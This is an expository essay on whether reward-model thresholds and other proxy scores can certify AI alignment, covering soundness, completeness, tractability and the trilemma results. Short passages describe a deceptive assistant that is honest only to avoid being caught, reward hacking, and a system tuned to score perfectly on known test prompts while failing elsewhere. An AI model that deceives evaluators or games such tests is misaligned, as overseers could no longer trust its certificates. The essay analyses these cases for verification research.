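# Reward thresholds and other proxy scores as certificates for AI systems: completeness, tractability and soundness

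## What it means to certify an AI system by a score

Certifying an AI system means declaring that it has some property, such as following its users' intentions or never passing private data to strangers. Nobody can determine whether a large neural network has such a property just by inspecting its weights. An easier substitute is to compute a single score for every system by the same procedure and certify each system whose score reaches a fixed threshold. The score might come from a benchmark, a language model that grades other models' answers, or a reward model, which is a network that developers train on human preferences to score any response to a prompt.

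*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) classifies the reward threshold as complete and tractable but not sound. The procedure takes little computation and certifies every system that reaches the threshold, but some of those systems lack the property it is meant to certify. People who use the certificate as evidence can accept some of these errors if they have an idea how many there are, but people who use it as a guarantee cannot accept any.

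### How comparisons become a number

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure by which developers turn a language model that merely continues text into one that follows instructions. Labellers find it hard to write an ideal answer to a prompt and much easier to pick the better of two, so developers collect pairs. Getting from pairs to numbers takes an assumption, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the usual one: every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, its reward, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

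$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Rewards of 10 and 9 give the same prediction as rewards of −3 and −4.

To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and says the result is "not an absolute measurement device" (the comparisons do not determine even the zero point of the scale).

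The paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes how such a score is made. About 40 contractors did the labelling. The team had some 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and for each one a labeller ranked between four and nine responses, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Labellers with the same instructions agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The team also knowingly trained the reward model on something other than its full aim. For the training data, labellers put helpfulness to the user first, even where a request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the team really cared about.

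The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that fits the labels well will learn that preference too.

In the last step of RLHF, developers train the language model itself to earn high rewards. Write $\pi$ for the model, as a probability distribution over responses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the version from which training starts, and $\rho$ for the distribution of prompts. Training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

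$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's responses drift away from those of the starting version, and $\beta$ sets its strength. This penalty is a standard precaution against trusting the reward too much. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the model may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of getting better.

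### The threshold verifier and its errors

A reward belongs to one response. To score a whole system, an evaluator collects prompts, lets the system answer them, averages the rewards and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The outcome is a proxy score, $\hat{A}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the system's parameters: a computable number that takes the place of the property itself. The InstructGPT team already used reward-model scores in this spirit when it picked the best among its own fine-tuned models. Picking a winner only requires an order, though. Certification adds a cut-off, the threshold $\tau$:

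$$V(\theta) = \begin{cases}\text{certified} & \text{if } \hat{A}(\theta) \ge \tau\\ \text{not certified} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A verifier $V$ is any procedure that takes in a system and returns one of these two verdicts. Judging whether its verdicts are right requires knowing the property they are supposed to track. Agarwal writes this property as $A^*(\theta)$, a score from 0 to 1 in which 1 is perfect alignment, and counts a system as aligned if its score is at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, a system that scores 0.96 is aligned and one that scores 0.94 is misaligned.

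Agarwal thinks that nobody has an agreed $A^*$, and assumes one only to ask what would follow. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further, arguing that human values cannot supply a unique, fixed target because they conflict and change over time. He also insists that evaluators must settle the target beforehand, since almost any bad outcome looks "unintended" in hindsight. But the definitions work just as well for a narrow target that somebody can write down, such as "this agent takes only actions on the approved list", and the objection is much weaker for such targets.

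Given a target, three properties describe a verifier. It is sound if every system it certifies meets the target:

$$V(\theta) = \text{certified} \;\Rightarrow\; A^*(\theta) \ge 1-\delta$$

It is complete if it certifies every system that meets the target, which is the same arrow the other way round:

$$A^*(\theta) \ge 1-\delta \;\Rightarrow\; V(\theta) = \text{certified}$$

A certification procedure is tractable if it finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system. If the time grows as $n^2$, for example, a network with twice as many parameters takes four times as long to check. Exponential time can double with only a few more parameters, which makes large models impractical to check.

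| | Certified ($\hat{A} \ge \tau$) | Rejected ($\hat{A} < \tau$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** ($A^* \ge 1-\delta$) | correct certificate | false rejection: completeness fails |
| **Misaligned** ($A^* < 1-\delta$) | false certificate: soundness fails | correct rejection |

Any one of these properties is easy to get alone. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, one that certifies everything is complete, and both run instantly. Getting all three together is hard, and a verifier can easily lack both soundness and completeness. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study in which language models check other models' answers, describes how a checker near the limit of its competence rejects good arguments and accepts flawed ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the checkers' verdicts fell nearly to chance level.

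Raising the threshold $\tau$ can only remove false certificates and add false rejections, and there may be no threshold that eliminates both errors. For example, if an aligned system has a proxy score of 0.70 and a misaligned one has a score of 0.90, a threshold at or below 0.70 certifies both, one above 0.90 rejects both, and anything in between certifies only the misaligned one.

### Three meanings of "complete"

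The word "complete" can blur three claims about a reward threshold, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest property is universal applicability, which means that an evaluator can compute the score for any submitted system. It does not guarantee that any of the resulting verdicts are correct.

A verifier has proxy-relative completeness if it certifies every system whose proxy score $\hat{A}$ is at least $\tau$. The threshold verifier has this property by definition, even if $\hat{A}$ is unrelated to what it is meant to measure.

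Completeness is the empirical claim that the verifier certifies every *aligned* system. It is false if even one aligned system scores below the threshold, which could happen if the system gives correct but curt answers and the labellers preferred long ones.

The March 2026 version of Agarwal's paper calls the property "generality" and defines it to include completeness with respect to $A^*$, but it credits the reward threshold with generality because the score applies to any system on any input, which is universal applicability rather than completeness. The revised version uses the term "completeness" and states that it holds "relative to the proxy objective". Neither version shows that a reward threshold certifies every aligned system. Soundness relative to the proxy would also hold trivially, because every certified system has $\hat{A} \ge \tau$. The threshold is classified as complete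 but unsound only because completeness is measured against the proxy and soundness against the target.

Britain's driving theory test is an example of this. Learners need 43 points out of 50 on a multiple-choice part and 44 out of 75 on a video test on spotting hazards, according to the government's guide *Pass mark and test result*. They need the pass certificate to book the practical driving test. Suppose the government dropped the practical test and treated the theory pass as a licence to drive. The new scheme would be easy to run, since candidates get their result at the test centre. It would also apply very widely, because people with a provisional licence can take the theory test, in most cases from their 17th birthday, according to the companion guide *Theory test*. Everybody who reached both marks would get a licence, so the scheme would be complete relative to its proxy.

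Would the licence holders be able to drive? The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs both tests, and DVSA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) puts the share of learners who fail the practical test at the first attempt at around 50%. Nearly all of them had passed the theory test, which was a condition of booking. If the practical test is the target, then about half of these learners would have held a false certificate on that day. (The practical test is itself a proxy for safe driving over the following decades, and a nervous candidate may fail it and still drive well.)

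False rejections are much harder to count here. Someone who handles a car well but cannot pass the multiple-choice questions never takes the practical test, so the pass rates don't reveal the false rejection. Evaluators of AI systems have the same problem if they closely examine only the systems that passed. They can find false certificates that way, but they learn nothing about completeness.

A simple software test can be complete with respect to its target. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines soundness and completeness using the set $Y$ of correct programs and the set $Z$ of programs the verifier accepts. The verifier is sound if $Z \subseteq Y$ and complete if $Y \subseteq Z$. The paper's example is a program that should recognise prime numbers, with a single test that checks whether it returns "true" for the input 3. The program `return n == 3` passes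 but is useless, so the test is unsound. A stricter pass mark would not help, because the program already has the highest possible score. The test is still complete, because every correct program returns "true" for 3. A reward threshold doesn't come with this guarantee. An aligned system need not please the labellers whose choices shaped the reward model, so we have to find out whether it reaches $\tau$.

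Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs by mathematical proof, is sound, but Wilf and colleagues note that it is sound only with respect to the specification. If the programmer specifies only that a sorting routine's output must be in order, a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification. Verus is also incomplete, because no general-purpose analysis of programs in a language like Rust can be both sound and complete. It rejects some correct programs until someone supplies more of the proof.

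### Evidence or guarantee

Agarwal uses "certificate" in the strong sense of a guarantee that holds in every case. Certifying a sorting procedure, for example, requires a proof that it works on every admissible list, however many lists it has already sorted correctly. Likewise, a single misaligned system above the threshold refutes the certificate. Agarwal adds that false assurance may be worse than none if it stops people from investigating further.

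Industrial certification uses a weaker sense of the term. The *attestation* (2013) entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines attestation as a statement, after a review, that somebody has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements. It notes that this assurance is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. In this sense, a reward threshold can support an honest certificate, as long as the specified requirement is "average reward of at least $\tau$ on these prompts". Problems arise when a buyer or regulator reads the same certificate as a statement about $A^*$.

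How strong an average score is as evidence depends on the target. Suppose a system scores 0.95 on 999 of 1,000 prompts and 0 on the remaining one, where it helps somebody build a weapon. Its average is 0.949, so it passes a threshold of 0.9. That is probably the right verdict if the target is usefulness on a typical day, but if the target is that the system never gives such help, the average hides the only prompt that matters. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety claims have to bound the worst case, so the 0.1% of failures behind a benchmark score of 99.9% are more informative than the score.

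None of this rules out certification in every case. Großmann, who is otherwise pessimistic, notes that results like Agarwal's concern the worst case and do not show that every restricted system or narrow property is hard to verify. Engineers also certify medical devices and aircraft controls without complete proofs. As Agarwal describes the practice, they define a target, compute how far the product deviates from it, and accept a deviation below a limit that they justify by the consequences of failure. A reward threshold also compares a number with a limit, but an evaluator who computes $\hat{A}$ has not computed a deviation from $A^*$. Training a reward model does not tie a proxy score of, say, 0.8 to any particular level of alignment. Someone has to establish that link separately, by proving something about the relation between the two scores or by checking scored systems against the target.

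## The formal argument that a threshold is complete and tractable but not sound

Agarwal classifies reward thresholds while proving a trilemma: a verifier can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. The classification takes up three sentences of the revised paper and doesn't follow from the trilemma. The trilemma implies that a tractable verifier must lack soundness, completeness or both, but it doesn't determine which a particular threshold lacks.

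### The barriers and the pairs

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, derives the trilemma from three barriers. Checking a network on every possible input takes too much computation. Two systems can behave identically and still pursue different goals. A finite number of tests cannot settle a property that depends on infinitely many inputs. Agarwal acknowledges that earlier researchers established each of these points, and says the new contributions are the framework that joins them, the methods that achieve each pair of properties, and the argument that the barriers are independent. The revision of May 2026, retitled *No Certificate for Alignment*, relies only on the computation and finite-testing barriers and gives a theorem for each.

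The barrier about goals matters only if the target $A^*$ depends on what a system is trying to do as well as on what it does. Suppose two assistants give the same answer to every possible prompt, one because training gave it the goal of honesty and the other because it calculates that people would catch a lie. They have the same score on $A^*$ if it concerns only answers, so a verifier doesn't need to distinguish them, but if $A^*$ concerns goals, no number of prompts will separate them. A reward model takes only prompts and responses as input, so it gives both assistants the same average reward, and a reward threshold cannot support a certificate about goals.

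For each pair of properties, Agarwal names a method that has it:

| Pair | Method | What the method checks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | exact solvers for small networks | a linear condition on the network's output | speed: the worst case takes exponential time |
| Sound and tractable | bound propagation | a condition on a limited region of inputs | any verdict on inputs outside the region |
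| Complete and tractable | reward threshold | whether the average reward reaches $\tau$ | soundness with respect to $A^*$ |

All of these methods replace $A^*$ with something easier to check. An exact solver can prove that a network's output never falls below 0.5, but somebody still has to argue that this condition captures alignment. Bound propagation can prove that a condition holds on a region, but the system may receive inputs from outside it. Agarwal mentions both problems and still counts these methods as sound, because they are sound for the condition they check. By that standard, the reward threshold would also be sound, and so would have all three properties.

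Holding reward thresholds to a higher standard is somewhat justified. Developers train reward models to stand in for human judgement, so people are more likely to read a reward score as a statement about alignment than to read a linear condition on one output that way. But the table then compares methods by different standards, so readers learn less than it seems when they conclude from it that solvers are sound and reward thresholds are not.

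### The cost of checking every input

Agarwal's theorem on computation is that no sound and complete verifier can finish in polynomial time. It covers ordinary feed-forward networks, in which signals pass from layer to layer without loops. Many such networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output 0 for negative ones, so each unit is either on or off. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and checking a linear condition is easy. But a network with 50 units has up to $2^{50}$ on–off patterns, about a thousand trillion, and every further unit can double the number.

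Good solvers skip most patterns, but no known way of doing so is fast for every network. The problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem has to assume it.

For systems that can run arbitrary programs, no algorithm can verify alignment soundly and completely, however long it is given. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof, which goes back to Rice in 1953. Suppose that a program counts as aligned only if it answers every request safely, so a program that never answers is not aligned. Given any program $M$ and input $w$, we can write a new program that responds to every request by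 first running $M$ on $w$, discarding the result, and then answering exactly as some known safe system would. The new program is aligned if $M$ finishes on $w$, and misaligned if $M$ runs forever, because then it never answers. A sound and complete verifier could therefore be used to decide whether $M$ finishes on $w$, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

Agarwal says that, in the trilemma, a verifier can be both sound and complete if it doesn't have to be fast, but the solvers in the table achieve this only for bounded networks. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, no verifier can be both sound and complete, even with unlimited time.

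A reward threshold is still easy to compute because the threshold verifier doesn't compute $A^*$. As a result, it must be wrong about some systems. The scorer and $\tau$ determine whether it wrongly certifies or wrongly rejects them.

### Two systems that give the same answers

The theorem on finite testing has a much simpler proof. A verifier that runs in polynomial time can query a system on only finitely many inputs. Suppose an aligned system and a misaligned one give the same outputs on all those inputs but differ somewhere else. The verifier has the same evidence about both, so it returns the same verdict on both, and must either certify the misaligned system or reject the aligned one. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because the same answers lead to the same next query.

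The proof requires such a pair of systems to exist, which means that $A^*$ must depend on inputs that the verifier has not tried. This is a mild assumption for language models. There are about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, so an evaluator who tries a million prompts leaves nearly all of them untested.

Agarwal illustrates the theorem with a family of very small systems. Inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and each system has a single parameter $\theta$:

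$$f_\theta(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

We can think of 1 as the safe answer. A system is aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05, meaning that it gives the safe answer on at least 95% of the range. When the verifier queries the system at $x$, it learns only whether $\theta$ lies below $x$.

How many aligned systems must a sound verifier reject? Agarwal's answer for a deterministic verifier with $n$ queries is a miss rate of at least

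$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}$$

Because $n$ queries cut the range from 0 to 1 into $n+1$ stretches, the longest stretch has length at least $1/(n+1)$. All systems whose $\theta$ lies in the same stretch give the same answers to every query. Suppose the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems is in the middle of the longest stretch, with aligned systems below it and misaligned ones above. The verifier cannot tell the systems in this stretch apart, so a sound verifier has to reject them all. It therefore rejects aligned systems that take up at least $1/(2(n+1))$ of the full range, which is 5% for 9 queries and 0.5% for 99.

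The weak point of this derivation is that somebody places the boundary *after* seeing the queries. An evaluator who knows that the boundary is 0.05 can ask one question, at $x = 0.05$. Any system with a smaller $\theta$ answers 1 and any system with a larger $\theta$ answers 0, so this query separates $\theta = 0.04$ from $\theta = 0.06$. With one query, the bound gives a miss rate of at least 25% for the worst boundary, but for the boundary in the example the verifier misclassifies only the system with $\theta$ exactly 0.05, which is aligned but answers 0 because 0.05 doesn't exceed 0.05.

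No finite number of extra queries corrects that last mistake without creating others, since some systems with $\theta$ slightly above 0.05 will always give the same answers as the one at 0.05. So the theorem still holds when the boundary is known, but in this example the evaluator misjudges only one system out of a continuum. A verifier can be nearly perfect in practice despite an impossibility result of this kind.

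Language models are harder to evaluate than the system in this example. The evaluator in the example knows exactly which input to try because a single number determines whether the system is aligned, but nobody has a list of the prompts that would determine whether a language model is aligned. Placing the boundary after the queries is pessimistic, but for an evaluator who doesn't know where the failures are, it is more realistic than assuming that one well-chosen query will show whether the system is aligned.

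### A threshold on the example

The same systems also show what a threshold on a proxy score does. Suppose an evaluator queries each system at ten points: 0.02, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The proxy score $\hat{A}$ is the share of these points on which the system answers 1. Four systems and two thresholds are enough to see the problem:

| System | Proxy score | Aligned? | Verdict with $\tau = 1$ | Verdict with $\tau = 0.9$ |
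|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 0.01$ | 1.0 | yes | certified | certified |
| $\theta = 0.04$ | 0.9 | yes | rejected | certified |
| $\theta = 0.06$ | 0.9 | no | rejected | certified |
| $\theta = 0.15$ | 0.8 | no | rejected | rejected |

With a threshold of 1, the verifier certifies only systems with $\theta$ below 0.02. All of them are aligned, so the verifier is sound, but it rejects every aligned system from 0.02 to 0.05. Assuming the values of $\theta$ are evenly spread, that is 60% of the aligned systems. With a threshold of 0.9, the verifier certifies every system with $\theta$ below 0.1. This includes all the aligned systems, so it is complete, but it is not sound, because half of the systems it certifies are misaligned under the same assumption.

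Both verifiers are complete relative to the proxy, even though one rejects most aligned systems and the other rejects none. A developer therefore can't infer anything from proxy-relative completeness about how likely an aligned system is to be certified.

With an eleventh query at 0.05 and a threshold of 10/11, the verifier would certify exactly the systems with $\theta$ below 0.05, and its only error would again be the system at 0.05 itself. It would still be a threshold on an average score, but with better-chosen test questions.

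The example is also more favorable to thresholds than practice is. In it, a better system never gets a lower proxy score than a worse one, so every threshold is either sound or complete. A reward model doesn't guarantee this ordering. It may score a misaligned system above an aligned one, and a threshold between those scores is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts the misaligned system and rejects the aligned one.

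### Complete relative to what?

Agarwal's paper contains one tractable method that is complete with respect to the target, which is to certify everything. This method is useless, but it proves that a verifier can be complete and tractable without being sound, which is enough for the trilemma.

So far, people have shown only that the reward threshold is complete relative to its proxy. A threshold on the number of commas in a system's answers would be complete in the same sense.

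Agarwal's reason for denying soundness is more substantial. It is that the gap between the proxy and $A^*$ is "structural", which Agarwal supports by citing earlier work on reward hacking and the over-optimisation of reward models. The March version adds that the gap remains even if $A^*$ is computable, because $A^*$ depends on behaviour outside the tested inputs. But a gap alone doesn't make a threshold unsound. In the example, the system with $\theta = 0.01$ gives the safe answer on 99% of the range and has a proxy score of 100%, yet the threshold of 1 is sound. A threshold is unsound if some misaligned system scores at least $\tau$. If $\tau$ is high enough, there may be no such system, but then very few aligned systems may pass.

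It also helps to separate two sources of error that are both called a gap. The theorem on finite testing is about sampling error, which arises because the evaluator tries only some inputs, and which shrinks as the evaluator tries more. Suppose the evaluator picks query points at random and certifies a system if it gives the safe answer on at least 97% of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance that a given misaligned system passes is at most $e^{-2n(0.02)^2}$. About 5,800 queries bring this below 1%. Agarwal recommends this kind of probabilistic guarantee for evaluators who give up strict soundness.

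The other error lies in the *scorer*. If a reward model scores confident wrong answers above hesitant right ones, increasing the sample from 5,800 prompts to 5 million only measures that bias more precisely. The average converges to the system's expected reward, which may be far from $A^*$. The calculation above works only because the evaluator in the example can see whether each answer is the safe one. Agarwal admits that nobody has a ground truth for $A^*$ from which to calculate the probability of a false certificate, so the probabilistic guarantee for reward thresholds is still a proposal that cannot yet state that probability.

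Relative completeness can be a substantial property, as it is in the logic of programs. Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, proved that Hoare's logic, a set of rules for proving programs correct, is relatively complete. As *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) explains, the rules can derive every true claim about a program's results if they can use all true statements about the data and the language can express the intermediate conditions. This result could have turned out false, and *On Completeness Results of Hoare Logic Relative to the Standard Model* (2017) notes that Clarke found programming languages for which relative completeness fails.

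### Verifiers that read the weights

The query argument assumes a black-box verifier, which has access only to a system's outputs on the inputs it tries. A white-box verifier can also read the system's parameters. In Agarwal's example, it would be sound, complete and extremely fast, because it could look up $\theta$ and compare it with 0.05. It would return the right verdict even for the system at exactly 0.05.

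Agarwal states the theorem on finite testing too broadly. As stated, it rules out completeness for any sound and tractable verifier, but the proof covers only verifiers that learn about a system by querying it. Agarwal presents this theorem and the computational one as independent barriers, each enough to rule out the ideal verifier. For verifiers that read the weights, only the computational theorem applies, and it is conditional and concerns the worst case.

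The query argument applies in full to reward thresholds despite this objection. A reward model takes in only a prompt and a response, so any two systems that give the same responses to the test prompts get the same average reward, whatever their weights contain.

The formal argument doesn't apply to the verifier in Agarwal's experiment. Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs, 32 ReLU units and one output. The safety condition was that the output should be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. After 5,000 training steps, the network reached 95% accuracy on a grid of test points. Agarwal then tried to certify it with interval bound propagation, which uses the network's weights. This method starts with a range of values for each input, calculates the range of possible values for each unit in the next layer, and continues until it has a guaranteed lower bound on the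 output.

The method never issues a false certificate, but its bounds can be much looser than necessary. For example, a network might feed its input $x$ through two identical units, subtract one unit's output from the other's and add 0.6. For any positive $x$ the result is 0.6. But if $x$ ranges from 0.5 to 1, interval propagation bounds each unit between 0.5 and 1 without tracking that the two are always equal. Its lower bound for the network's output is therefore $0.5 - 1 + 0.6 = 0.1$, which is below the required 0.5, so it returns no verdict. If $x$ ranges only from 0.5 to 0.6, the lower bound is 0.5 and the network passes.

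Agarwal ran the method on ten boxes of increasing size inside the safe region. The largest box it certified covered 49% of the region. For the whole region, the guaranteed lower bound was 0.0002. Agarwal takes this as a measure of the gap implied by the theorem on finite testing.

That reading doesn't seem right. The theorem on finite testing doesn't apply to this method, which uses the network's weights, and the network is too small for the computational barrier to matter. With two inputs, each ReLU unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner. A computer could do an exact check in a fraction of a second. Cutting the region into smaller boxes and certifying each one may also work. In the toy network above, five intervals of width 0.1 cover the range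 from 0.5 to 1, and all five pass.

The 95% accuracy also leaves open the possibility that the network breaks the safety condition somewhere in the full region. If it does, the method was right to withhold the certificate, and the experiment hasn't found a failure of completeness. The experiment does show that one fast and sound method becomes too cautious as the region grows, but it involves no proxy score, so it has no bearing on reward thresholds.

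### A trilemma without sampling

Gumbau Mezquita derives a similar trilemma without relying on queries. A verifier that is both sound and complete always returns the right verdict, so it decides whether a system is aligned. If it is also tractable, it does this in polynomial time. Any proof that alignment cannot be decided in polynomial time therefore rules out a verifier with all three properties.

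Gumbau Mezquita gives two such results for finite systems. For one fixed environment, exhaustive search will eventually settle the question, but the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. It is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. No algorithm can settle the question for all finite environments, by a theorem Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

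Gumbau Mezquita describes the earlier trilemma as confined to statistical testing and this one as its structural counterpart. That description understates Agarwal's work, which includes a theorem on computation that does not involve sampling. The new derivation also has a questionable premise. The PSPACE-hardness applies to alignment conditions that need a logic with unrestricted recursion, and Gumbau Mezquita asserts that conditions for a self-improving system inherently need one. In some weaker logics, a fixed condition can be checked in polynomial time, and a narrow target such as "this agent takes only actions on the approved list" may well be expressible in one of them.

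We can learn more about reward thresholds from a later theorem in the same paper. Gumbau Mezquita calls a verifier faithful if it certifies every system that behaves correctly on all the inputs it inspects. Every faithful verifier that inspects a finite set of inputs certifies some misaligned system, such as one that behaves correctly on those inputs and incorrectly on all others. A verifier that is not faithful rejects some system that behaves correctly on every inspected input, so it would also reject an aligned system that gives the same answers on those inputs and behaves correctly on all others.

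A reward threshold on a fixed set of prompts must be either unsound or incomplete. It is unsound if it certifies every system that answers all the test prompts correctly, and incomplete if it rejects even one such system, perhaps because the reward model gave low scores to answers that were correct but short. Finite testing alone can prove no more than this about reward thresholds, and it gives no reason to expect a given threshold to be unsound and complete rather than sound and incomplete.

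Gumbau Mezquita grants that a system that behaves correctly only on the test prompts is unlikely to arise by accident. Someone would need to know the test prompts to build one. The theorem proves that a false certificate is possible, but estimating how often one occurs requires other evidence.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that modify themselves. No algorithm can decide in general whether a property that holds now will survive the next modification, so each changed system needs a new certificate. Reward thresholds are practical here because an evaluator can recompute an average reward after every update with far less work than a full formal proof would take, although the new score has all the weaknesses of the old one.

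### What the worst case leaves open

Großmann relates these theorems to many earlier hardness results. Verification was already hard for ordinary software, and checking even simple properties of one simplified kind of transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can require an exponential amount of memory. Großmann argues that worst-case analysis is right for anyone who wants a general guarantee, because such a guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases.

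Worst-case results don't rule out better results for restricted classes of systems. For reward thresholds the improvement can be large, because soundness and completeness both depend on which systems people submit. In the ten-query example, if developers only submit systems with $\theta$ below 0.02 or at least 0.1, the thresholds of 1 and 0.9 give the same verdicts, all of them correct. The scorer and the queries are the same as before, but developers no longer submit the systems for which the thresholds gave wrong verdicts.

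If developers learn which ten points the evaluator queries and adjust their systems to answer 1 there, the submitted systems may no longer resemble the family $f_\theta$. A system could get a perfect score by answering 1 at those ten points and 0 everywhere else.

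## Computing one score for every system

Agarwal calls the reward threshold tractable because the proxy score takes only a forward pass, in which an input goes through a network's layers once. But one forward pass of a reward model scores one response, and the proxy score is an average over many. To score a model $\pi$ on a prompt $x$, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, use its expected reward:

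$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]$$

The score for one prompt is the average reward over all the responses the model might give, each weighted by its probability. Averaging these scores over prompts gives the system's proxy score $\hat{A}$. Most of the computation goes into generating the responses. A language model usually needs one forward pass per token, so generating and scoring a 500-token answer takes 500 passes of the system and one of the reward model.

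Any system that answers prompts in text can get a score this way, whoever built it. The score also depends on how the evaluator runs the system, so applying the procedure uniformly takes some care. Hasanaliyev and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature sets how random the choice of each token is). *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how reward models compare responses to different prompts, sampled its reference responses at 0.7. A uniform limit on length can also affect systems unequally. Among 3,246 answers that *Poolwise* generated for one benchmark, 142 from one model and 30 from the other reached the limit.

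### The exact average is out of reach

$\hat{A}$ is hard to compute exactly. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) writes such an average as a sum over all possible strings, of which there are infinitely many. A length limit makes the sum finite but hardly easier to compute, because there are about $|V|^T$ sequences of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives this count for a similar calculation. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the count is again about $10^{470}$.

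There is also no general shortcut, unless some counting problems thought to be hard turn out to be easy. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves this for a closely related quantity, the total probability that a model's output ends at a given length. The proof starts from a logical formula with $m$ true-or-false variables and builds a model that writes $m$ random symbols, one for each variable. If these values make the formula true, the model stops; otherwise it writes one more symbol and then stops. The probability that the output ends after $m$ symbols is therefore the fraction of the $2^m$ assignments that make the formula true, so anyone who can compute it exactly can count those assignments. Counting them is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

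The same construction works for rewards. If a scorer gives 1 to the short outputs and 0 to the long ones, the exact average reward is the same fraction. So if $\hat{A}$ means the exact average, even the proxy score is intractable in the worst case. An evaluator can only estimate it in polynomial time, and because the estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold, the reward threshold isn't strictly complete even relative to its own proxy.

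An evaluator can avoid this by defining the proxy more narrowly. If the system always picks its most probable next token, it gives one response per prompt, and its average score over 1,000 fixed prompts takes exactly 1,000 responses to compute. The verdict is exact but covers only those responses. Users who get randomly sampled answers, or who send other prompts, will see outputs that the evaluator didn't score.

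### How many responses are enough

Hoeffding's inequality also gives the number of responses an evaluator needs. In the form given by MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, if $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are independent, each $X_i$ lies between $a_i$ and $b_i$, and $S_n$ is their sum, then

$$P\big(|S_n - \mathbb{E}[S_n]| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n (b_i-a_i)^2}\right)$$

With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the sum in the denominator is just $n$. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the average $\bar{R}$ is an error of $n\varepsilon$ in the sum, so we can put $t = n\varepsilon$:

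$$P\big(|\bar{R} - \hat{A}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To keep this probability at or below $\alpha$, it is enough to draw

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

responses. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $n$ is $\ln(40)/0.0002$, or 18,445.

| Largest error | Responses for 95% confidence | Responses for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
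| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra responses, but ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger system needs no more responses than a small one, although each response takes more computation to generate. In this sense Agarwal is right about tractability, as long as the evaluator accepts a margin of error.

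The bound is also pessimistic, because it allows for rewards at the extremes of 0 and 1. If most rewards lie close together, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the usual normal approximation gives the same precision with about 400 responses. But the evaluator has to estimate that standard deviation from the same sample, which may miss rare responses that would have raised the estimate.

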